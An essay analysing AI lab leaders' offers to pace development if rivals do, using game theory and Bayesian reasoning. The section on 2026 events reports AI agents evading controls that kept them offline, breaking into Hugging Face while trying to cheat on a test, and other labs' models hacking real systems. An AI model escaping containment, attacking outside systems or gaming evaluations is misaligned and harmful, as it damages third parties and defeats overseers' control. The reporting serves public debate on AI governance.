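# AI leaders' offers to slow down if rivals do, and their calls for regulation

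## The two kinds of statement and the two readings of them

Several heads of the leading AI companies have said that they would slow AI development if their rivals did the same. Several have also asked governments to impose legally binding rules on the industry, including their own companies. Such statements go back to at least 2023 and became much more frequent in 2026. On September 12, 2026, the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), and all four companies continued to develop AI.

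Some observers conclude from these statements that AI leaders would rather go slower but that competition keeps them from doing so. Others conclude that the companies give up nothing by making them and benefit commercially and politically.

### The speakers

Each of the four leaders runs or helps to lead a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He still held that title on December 1, 2026, when Moore (2026) covered his appearance at an Amazon conference in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*. Dario Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

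Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran it, later as part of Google, until August 5, 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis therefore made his July 2026 statements as chief executive and his September statements as chairman, when he no longer ran the lab day to day.

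Elon Musk is chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX and heads its AI arm, SpaceXAI. The AI business was called xAI until July 2026, five months after it merged with SpaceX (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Musk announced on October 4 that it would become SpaceXSI, because President Donald Trump wanted the term "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026) reported the next day that the change had no date.

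### Offers, requests and the meaning of "pacing"

A conditional offer is a statement that the speaker would slow or pause AI development if named others did the same. Amodei made one in September 2026, and the other leaders have made theirs on different terms. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is to give outside inspectors lasting, employee-like access to the company. The second step limits the speed of progress, and Amodei made it conditional: "The second step requires industry-wide coordination." He did not specify in that sentence how much Anthropic would slow down or when.

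A call for binding rules is a request that government impose legal duties on AI companies, including the speaker's own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote that "effective AI safety legislation should have at least 5 central elements", including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Altman and Hassabis had published their own regulatory proposals by the summer. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Hassabis's proposal would start with voluntary reviews of new models and could become mandatory later, so only the later stage counts as a call for binding rules.

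An offer to slow down if rivals do depends more on the speaker's honesty than a call for regulation does. Rivals who accept the offer must trust the other side to keep to it, or find a way to check. A law binds the company whether or not its chief executive meant the request, so a call for regulation is better judged by what the rules would require and whom they would burden. Leaders often combine the two. When Amodei committed Anthropic to the outside inspectors, he also called on governments to require the same of every other frontier company.

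Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing more capable models. The word "pacing" spread after July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. Amodei adopted the term but distinguished it from a pause. Under pacing, he wrote, training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm this. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

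Some of his critics want exactly that. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction.

The distinction matters for judging whether a leader has kept his word. A lab that keeps training has not paused, but it may be pacing, and outsiders will struggle to tell because they cannot see how fast it would otherwise have gone. Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". That is why he described the embedded evaluators as the step that makes any pacing commitment verifiable.

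### What changed in 2026

One of Amodei's two reasons for his call to slow down was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so that each generation can speed up the next. He put the start of a drastic acceleration at roughly the summer of 2026 and feared that the process could become too fast for people to understand and control the results. Altman announced on September 29 that OpenAI had reached its goal of building an AI research intern (Constantin 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

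The other reason was the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills, its AI agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

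These events could have changed an honest person's mind. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

But AI leaders also had self-interested reasons to speak during those months. Berkowitz noted that midterm elections were 51 days away, that data centers had become unpopular, that members of Congress were pressing for action and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. He suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The timing of the statements fits both readings, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them.

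### The two readings

On the structural reading, leaders mean what they say, but competition keeps them from acting on it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The argument comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If this reading is right, the leaders are asking for help, and the useful response is to build the agreement, law or means of inspection that would let everyone slow down together.

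On the cheap-talk reading, the leaders give up nothing by making these statements, would make them whatever they intended, and serve their companies' interests by doing so. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, gave a version of this reading in September. He wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside AI researchers who say they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

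A chief executive can sincerely want a rule that would also hurt competitors, so showing that the statements serve the company does not prove they are insincere. The damaging part of the cheap-talk reading is the claim that the leader would have said the same thing even without meaning it.

### Two questions that people often merge

The structural reading combines two claims. The first is that the leader is sincere, meaning he would slow down if his conditions were met, whatever he feels about it in the meantime. The second is that competition would stop a sincere leader from slowing down alone. Either claim can be true without the other, which gives four combinations.

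| | Competition would stop a lab from slowing alone | A lab could slow alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader is sincere** | He races now and would slow if rivals did | He could slow now and does not |
| **The leader is insincere** | He races now and would find a new excuse if rivals slowed | He races by choice and blames competition |

The lab keeps racing in all four cases, so we can't tell from the racing which case is real. An insincere leader in a real race is especially hard to recognise, because what he says about competition is true and he behaves like a sincere leader in the same position until rivals accept his offer.

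A leader who could slow down and does not may still be sincere about wanting to. Public argument tends to overlook this possibility, and people usually treat proof that a lab had room to slow as proof that its chief executive was lying. He may overestimate how quickly rivals would overtake him. He may also want a slower pace but want other things more. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and anyone who reasons from such a case will count the lives lost in every month of delay. He also holds that a company can do more to move the rest of the industry toward safer practices when it leads, which gives a safety-minded person a reason to stay in front.

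Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best. The two views are compatible if Anthropic's leaders are sincere but are still going faster than they should.

The leaders' own words also suggest that the competitive constraint is not absolute. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This implies that he is able to stop, and that he continues because he judges that the danger does not yet justify stopping. Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI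 safety concerns* (2026). The Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) takes a middle position, saying that the labs could in theory slow down at any time but that domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and opposition from Trump stand in the way.

Competition limits how much a leader can slow down. Amodei says democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China. By the same logic, a lab that is some months ahead of its nearest rival can give up some of those months without falling behind, but not years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing, far more than the American lead allows. A leader might therefore be able to slow down modestly, but not by as much as he thinks safety requires.

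The best response from outsiders depends on which combination is real. Sincere leaders who cannot act alone need an agreement they can trust. Sincere leaders who could act alone but don't might respond to better arguments, or to pressure from employees and the public. Only enforceable rules will work on insincere leaders.

### When a statement is evidence

A statement is evidence for one reading over another only if it is more likely under that reading. Even if a sincere leader would probably make a statement, it is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere leader would be less likely to make it.

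Suppose that 90% of sincere leaders would offer to slow down if rivals did, and that 80% of insincere ones would too, because the offer requires no sacrifice and makes them look responsible. Nobody has measured these figures, which only illustrate the arithmetic. Among 100 leaders, half of them sincere, 45 sincere leaders and 40 insincere ones would make the offer. About 53% of the 85 offers would therefore come from sincere leaders, so hearing one should raise a listener's confidence that the leader is sincere by only about three points, from 50%.

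In general, with S for "sincere", I for "insincere" and E for the statement, Bayes' rule gives

P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / [P(E | S) × P(S) + P(E | I) × P(I)].

How much the statements should change someone's mind depends on the ratio of 90 to 80, or 1.125. A ratio that close to 1 changes little. Someone who thought sincerity 20% likely moves to 22%, and someone at 80% moves to 82%. This may be why admirers and critics can hear the same speeches and both feel confirmed in their views.

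Ten independent statements with that ratio would raise a 50% belief that a leader is sincere to about 76%. Ten speeches by the same leader would raise it by less, because whatever led him to give the first will usually lead him to give the rest. Silence would be more informative than speech here, since only 10% of sincere leaders and 20% of insincere ones would stay silent. If a leader never made the offer, the belief that he is sincere would fall from 50% to 33%.

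How strongly the statement suggests sincerity depends mainly on how often insincere leaders would make it. If making it would hurt them enough that only 30% did, the same offer would raise belief that a leader is sincere from 50% to 75%.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a test of this sort on the night of September 12. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape its regulation to its own advantage. Passing such a test would be good evidence of sincerity, because few insincere leaders would make the sacrifice.

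The stronger the competition, the less a leader's failure to slow down alone reveals about his sincerity. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a leader is sincere, and that 5% of insincere leaders would slow down alone. If labs have room to slow down, and 60% of sincere leaders would do it, then the chance that a leader who doesn't slow down is sincere falls to about 30%. If competition is so fierce that only 10% of sincere leaders would do it, the chance falls only to about 49%. Sacks had warned that same Saturday that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. To the extent that he is right, even a sincere leader would probably fail his test.

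## Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

Between 2018 and August 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and their leaders made several offers to slow down if rivals did certain things first. The terms vary a great deal. If a leader's terms are vague, he can always decide that nobody has met them, so outsiders need precise terms to tell later whether he kept his word.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

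The oldest such offer is in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it feared the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

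OpenAI's Charter promises more than any later offer, and it is the only offer that doesn't require another lab to slow down first. But OpenAI judges whether a rival's values are sound and how close that rival is to AGI, and the Charter names no outsider who could overrule it. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI better than humans at everything might be one or two years away. Even if OpenAI had believed him, it could have refused to help by saying that Anthropic was not careful enough or not ahead.

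In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed the Charter's clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside and imply that the company will put staying competitive first if it has to. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

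### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. Musk had not yet announced his AI company, xAI, so the pause he supported would have applied to other people's labs. No lab paused, and the institute wrote three years later in *Anthropic warns of AI self-improvement risks, considers a pause* (2026) that the letter "was not heeded".

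Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign the letter. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

Hassabis later told an interviewer that only the people who signed would have stopped, and that a pause is no use unless the whole world joins, including China. He also asked who would have monitored it. He argued that a pause could make things worse, because chips and data centers would keep improving during it. After a ten-year moratorium, a talented programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data center has now. He said the world would then depend on "random actors" instead of the few leading developers of 2023, who all knew one another.

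The first two objections are effectively conditions, since someone who holds them could support a pause that everyone joined and someone monitored. The argument about computing power would still apply if every lab stopped. It also concerns a much longer pause than the one in the letter. Chips do not improve enough in six months to give an individual the computing power of a data center.

Two months later, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not mention a pause. Fortune noted that Musk's name was missing this time. By mid-2023, three of the four leaders had publicly accepted that the danger was serious but had declined the one concrete proposal for slowing down.

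### Davos, January 2026

In September 2025 two campaigners went on hunger strike, Michaël Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's office in London and Guido Reichstadter outside Anthropic's in San Francisco. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading labs did. Hassabis did not make that pledge during the strike.

Four months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis a similar question. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied. He added that he had always dreamed of the labs working together scientifically as AGI drew near, according to a newsletter by Robert Wright quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

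In Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim describes the condition more broadly, as every company and country joining in. On either wording, Hassabis agreed to advocate for a pause but did not say that DeepMind would stop. The answer also fits what he had said about the 2023 letter, when he rejected a pause that only some labs would observe.

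Hassabis and Amodei appeared at the same meeting on a panel chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting might be good, so that society could get the transition right, and that this would require some coordination. He thought AGI was five to ten years away. Amodei, who expected it much sooner, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline and asked why the industry could not slow down to match it.

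Minton Beddoes said, "Well, you could just slow down." Amodei replied that they could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement enforceable on both sides would be very hard to reach. He proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips to China. The competition would then be between him and Hassabis, he said, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

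This condition is much narrower than the one Hassabis accepted from Chang. It requires a single change in American policy, then an agreement among a few American and British researchers. Amodei did not say what the terms would be, and he left out OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company, which would presumably have to join as well. Hashim thought the two men were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma and pleading for someone to step in. But if Amodei meant it, his remark suggests that he thought the Western labs could reach an agreement fairly easily and that their rivalry was not the main obstacle.

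He had been gloomier about China in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. He said AI has so much economic and military value that it would be rational for both countries to keep advancing it "absent very strong evidence of danger". That exception implies that clear proof of danger could change what both countries decide. He also called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. In February 2026 he told Ross Douthat, in The New York Times' *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.*, that the change from AI was coming within a low single-digit number of years and that he worried about whether people could adapt fast enough.

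### Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's alternative

Anthropic made its first detailed offer on June 4, 2026, at the end of *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of the company's own work AI was doing. Marina Favaro, who runs Anthropic's research institute, and co-founder Jack Clark said they wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that safety research and society could keep up. They described systems that would let developers check that others around the world had stopped. "If such systems existed, we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," they wrote, provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

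The offer therefore depends on someone first building a way to verify a slowdown, and on the other leading developers then slowing down subject to that verification. Favaro and Clark thought that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms. They acknowledged that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the chips and data it uses have many other uses, and that a lab that secretly carried on while the rest paused could take the lead. They pointed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that countries can build verification regimes for complex technologies. But such regimes took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark did not think the world had that long.

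They also didn't specify what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would adjudicate. Talks could fail over any of these without anyone breaking a promise. The wording is cautious too, because "we expect that we would" is a prediction of the company's behavior, not a commitment.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* says Anthropic gave few specifics and quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University: "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". A center at Fudan University in Shanghai, summarizing the report for Chinese readers, stressed the strict limits Anthropic had placed on its own proposal.

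Anyone who seriously wanted a verified pause would run into the same problems, so the complexity is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Anthropic also promised research and unspecified "actions" to help build the verification systems. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a pause by one lab is "achievable immediately", which a company looking only for an excuse might have left out. They argued that such a pause would accomplish much less because it would only change which lab was in front.

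OpenAI had published a different answer the day before. In a policy document announced in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the company argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", it wrote in a passage quoted by MLex (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026) presented the two positions together and noted that both companies were racing to sell shares to the public.

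There is a good argument for OpenAI's view, since a pace agreed among a few companies would affect everyone and be set by people nobody elected. But OpenAI could believe that governments should decide and still say what it would do in the meantime if its rivals were ready to slow down. It doesn't say this in the passage on pace. On these terms, OpenAI has no obligation to slow down until a government requires it by law.

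Altman and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, went a little further on June 8 in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organization to coordinate the leading AI efforts, and that one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Like Anthropic, they reasoned that commercial and national competition creates incentives that are hard to escape. They also listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals, and said that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. They saw no contradiction between this goal and a possible slowdown, because they expected to need such systems to make AI safe.

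The essay does not include a sentence of the form "if they stop, we will stop". Neither does OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, which treats "whether the whole field should slow development" as a global decision that safety research can inform. OpenAI had not said what would be enough to make it join a field-wide slowdown.

### Hassabis and Altman in July 2026

In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. If major risks emerged, the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Hassabis told Axios that the rules would cover every frontier-class model from any country (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

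This was more definite than his "I think so" in Davos. It named the participants, gave an institution the job of looking for the danger that would start a slowdown, and no longer required every company in the world to agree beforehand. Its weakness was that an American body could keep a foreign model off the American market but could not make a lab in another country stop training.

Later that month, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself against new capabilities. On July 29 he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and thought it was in everyone's interest, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

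Altman's offer is the least specific of them all. He named no rival who had to join, no event that would start the slowdown and no way of checking it. His remarks carry some weight because, by his own account, he had raised the subject with officials who could act on it. A leader who wanted only public credit would have had less reason to do that.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' statement appeared on July 28, the day before Altman's visit to Capitol Hill. Its signatories argued that society might need the option to buy time. They wanted the US government to back an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

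The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down, without requiring anyone to do so yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said that "they don’t want a pause". He said the companies wanted the option to slow down at some point, with third-party support when that time came.

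The launch list of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

These numbers are large for a public statement, but the signers are a small share of each company's staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a calculation, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. Senior people were much more likely to sign than the average employee. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines (a newer AI company), the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and several of Anthropic's founders.

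Amodei is among these prominent signatories, but Altman, Hassabis and Musk are not. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz remarked on the absence of Musk's company, xAI, at the launch. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed xAI among the signatories' employers, so some xAI staff may have signed in between.

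Staff and management at OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, were saying much the same thing, though the statement is sometimes read as a staff revolt against management. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the language, Axios reported. Nearly half of the launch signatories worked for Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed.

Meta's leaders were divided. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and said he was surprised by how much doom there was in the discussion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. His refusal shows that the head of a large AI company could decline to support pacing.

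People who wanted more criticized the wording. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, called the statement "softpedaling" in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces. He was most critical of the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought assumed that AI was good and needed only a little extra care. He preferred the aim to "address emerging risks" but found it ambiguous. He wrote that a casual reader would think of models that hack other companies, while many signatories had in mind machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but he thought this was deliberate and right because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the situation was.

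Because of that breadth, the signatories did not have to agree on when to slow down or with whom, and their own comments differ. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

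### The terms compared

The table leaves out the employees' statement, in which they asked for tools but promised nothing, and the 2023 letter, which the labs' leaders did not write.

| Offer | Who must join | How anyone would check | What the speaker promises | Who decides that the condition is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Nobody, but a careful rival must be close to AGI first | No method given | To stop competing and start assisting | OpenAI, case by case |
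| Hassabis to Bloomberg, January 2026 | All the other big AI companies, and on one account all countries | No method given | To advocate for a pause | Nobody named |
| Amodei in Davos, January 2026 | The US government, by ending chip sales to China, and then rival Western labs | No method given | To "work out" the competition with Hassabis | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Leading labs in several countries | Verification systems that do not yet exist | It "expects" to slow or temporarily pause | An open question |
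| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | The world, through an international organization | Shared safety standards | No stated action by OpenAI | The organization, "when needed" |
| Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Frontier labs | A US standards body that sees models before launch | A slowdown that labs could coordinate | Nobody named, though the body would look for risks |

The Charter has the strongest promise, but the company that made it decides when it applies. Anthropic's offer has the clearest condition but a softer promise. None of the six offers combines a firm promise with a condition that an outsider could confirm had been met.

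### Why it matters how many must join

The chance that a condition is met falls quickly as it requires more parties to agree. Suppose each party would agree with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* agree is then *p* to the power *n*. If *p* is 90%, the chance is 59% for five labs, about 12% for twenty parties, and about 0.5% for fifty.

Suppose that slowing down would cost a company $10 billion. An offer that depends on five labs has an expected cost of about $5.9 billion, while one that depends on fifty companies and governments has an expected cost of about $50 million. A company's leader could make either offer in a speech using nearly the same words. The true difference in expected cost is probably larger, because a company loses less by slowing down when no rival is left to take its customers.

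The assumption of independence is too pessimistic in one respect because, as Ball expected, many other countries would follow if the United States and China agreed. It is also too optimistic, because a rule that everyone must join gives each party a veto, and the last one to agree can demand large concessions before signing.

There can still be a good reason to insist on more participants, because a slowdown that leaves out a close rival may let that rival take the lead. Hassabis made this complaint in 2023, and Anthropic made it in 2026. How many labs must join depends on the slowdown's length and depth. If the leaders run at a fraction *s* of their normal speed for *T* months, a rival that works at the leaders' normal speed gains *T* × (1 − *s*) months on them. Only rivals that trail by less than that need to take part.

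A complete six-month stop has to include every lab less than six months behind. A lab nine months behind could carry on and would still be three months behind when the others resumed. Running at half speed for a year gives the same result. The six-month pause in the letter would have needed a handful of companies. By the end of a ten-year halt, almost anyone with enough chips could have caught up, so Hassabis was right that a moratorium of that length would need nearly the whole world.

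This arithmetic somewhat overstates how far the leaders can slow down without being overtaken, because a follower can copy released models or use AI to speed up its own research. Nobody can measure a lead in months very exactly either, so a prudent leader would add a margin. But a leader who asks for many more participants than the slowdown needs is less likely to have to keep the promise, and the extra demand makes no one safer.

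Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" comes closest to the right test. Hassabis's answer in Davos looks worse by this measure, though he was only accepting a hypothetical that Chang had posed. Agreeing to a pause that every big AI company has already agreed to is easy, and we can infer little from his answer about what he would do if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped and one Chinese lab did not.

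Limiting an offer to fewer labs does not help if its other conditions cannot be met. Anthropic does not have to act on its offer until someone has built a way to verify a pause. But it also promised to help build the verification systems, and outsiders can check whether it is spending money and assigning staff to that work long before any rival agrees to stop.

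## The argument that competition leaves no lab free to slow down alone

The conditions in these offers make sense only if a lab that slowed down alone would harm its own position and achieve little. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* thought so, and one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to McDowell (2026), who introduced a conversation with Hassabis at Stanford, Hassabis has called this "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worries about a race to the bottom among the top labs.

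Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lab that slows down alone loses its position.
2. Its rivals would not follow its example.
3. The danger would then remain, because a rival would build the dangerous system instead.
4. So a leader who wants a slowdown can only offer one on condition that others join.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If a lab lost nothing by slowing down, its leader could do it whatever rivals did. If rivals would follow, he ought to slow down first. If one lab's restraint made the world safer by itself, he would have a reason to accept some loss.

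### Two games

In a two-lab model, each lab must choose whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below measure how much a lab's leader values each result, counting everything he cares about, including profit, reputation and the risk of catastrophe.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game in which slowing alone is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
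| This lab races, the rival slows | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| This lab slows, the rival races | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Both labs race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slowing is best if the rival is likely enough to slow | Never | Above 50% | Above 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed. Promises do not help, because a lab whose rival believed its promise would gain by breaking it.

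Changing the 4 to a 2 produces an assurance game. A lab now does best by slowing if its rival slows and by racing if its rival races, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If the rival slows with probability *p*, the average payoff is 3*p* for slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above 50%. If the payoff for slowing alone is −3, the average payoff for slowing becomes 6*p* − 3, and the threshold rises to 80%.

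Two leaders could both want a slowdown and each be 70% sure the other would slow down too, but still race because each needs to be 80% sure. Competition alone would keep them racing, even though neither was lying about wanting a slowdown.

A leader who says "I would slow down if they did" is claiming that he would rather slow down together with his rivals than race past them while they hold back. Game theorists call a situation with these preferences an assurance game. A leader in a prisoner's dilemma can say the same thing, but he would keep racing if his rivals slowed down. Commentators often call the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, as Hashim did after Davos, and sympathize with the leaders trapped in it. If that label were accurate even after counting everything the leaders care about, their offers to slow down would be false.

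The two descriptions are consistent if the dilemma is only about money. Racing past a slower rival may bring the most revenue, but a leader who fears losing control of his own system may put little value on winning that way. That fear could lower his payoff for racing ahead from 4 to 2. Outsiders can estimate the revenue, but they largely have to trust the leader's word about the fear.

### What makes cooperation easier

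Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave a general condition for cooperation. All three were writing from OpenAI. By cooperating they meant keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which can include delaying a release. A company should cooperate if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *p* is the chance that the other company cooperates, *a* is the payoff when both cooperate, *b* the payoff from cooperating alone, *c* the payoff from taking advantage of a cooperative rival, and *d* the payoff when neither cooperates. Cooperation becomes more attractive as trust (*p*) rises, as *a* or *b* rises, and as *c* or *d* falls.

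With the numbers above, trust is enough to solve the assurance game but not the prisoner's dilemma, where a lab that is 100% sure its rival will slow still gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. Solving the prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for example by fining a lab more than one point for racing while others hold back. Askell and colleagues noted that every change that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the assurance game, which they call the stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. If the leaders are honest about what they want, they are in the assurance game, which is easier to solve.

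Repetition also encourages cooperation, since labs choose their pace again and again. Suppose a lab in the prisoner's dilemma breaks an agreement and gets 4 once, then 1 in every later round because its rival stops cooperating. If it had kept the agreement, it would have got 3 in every round. If each round counts *δ* times as much as the one before, keeping the agreement is better for the lab when *δ* is above one third. Even a selfish lab would then cooperate if it cared moderately about the future.

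That incentive weakens if one round could decide the race. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress might make AI development more like a single game than a repeated one. Recursive self-improvement could have this effect, because a lab that cheated for a few months might get so far ahead that its rivals could no longer punish it.

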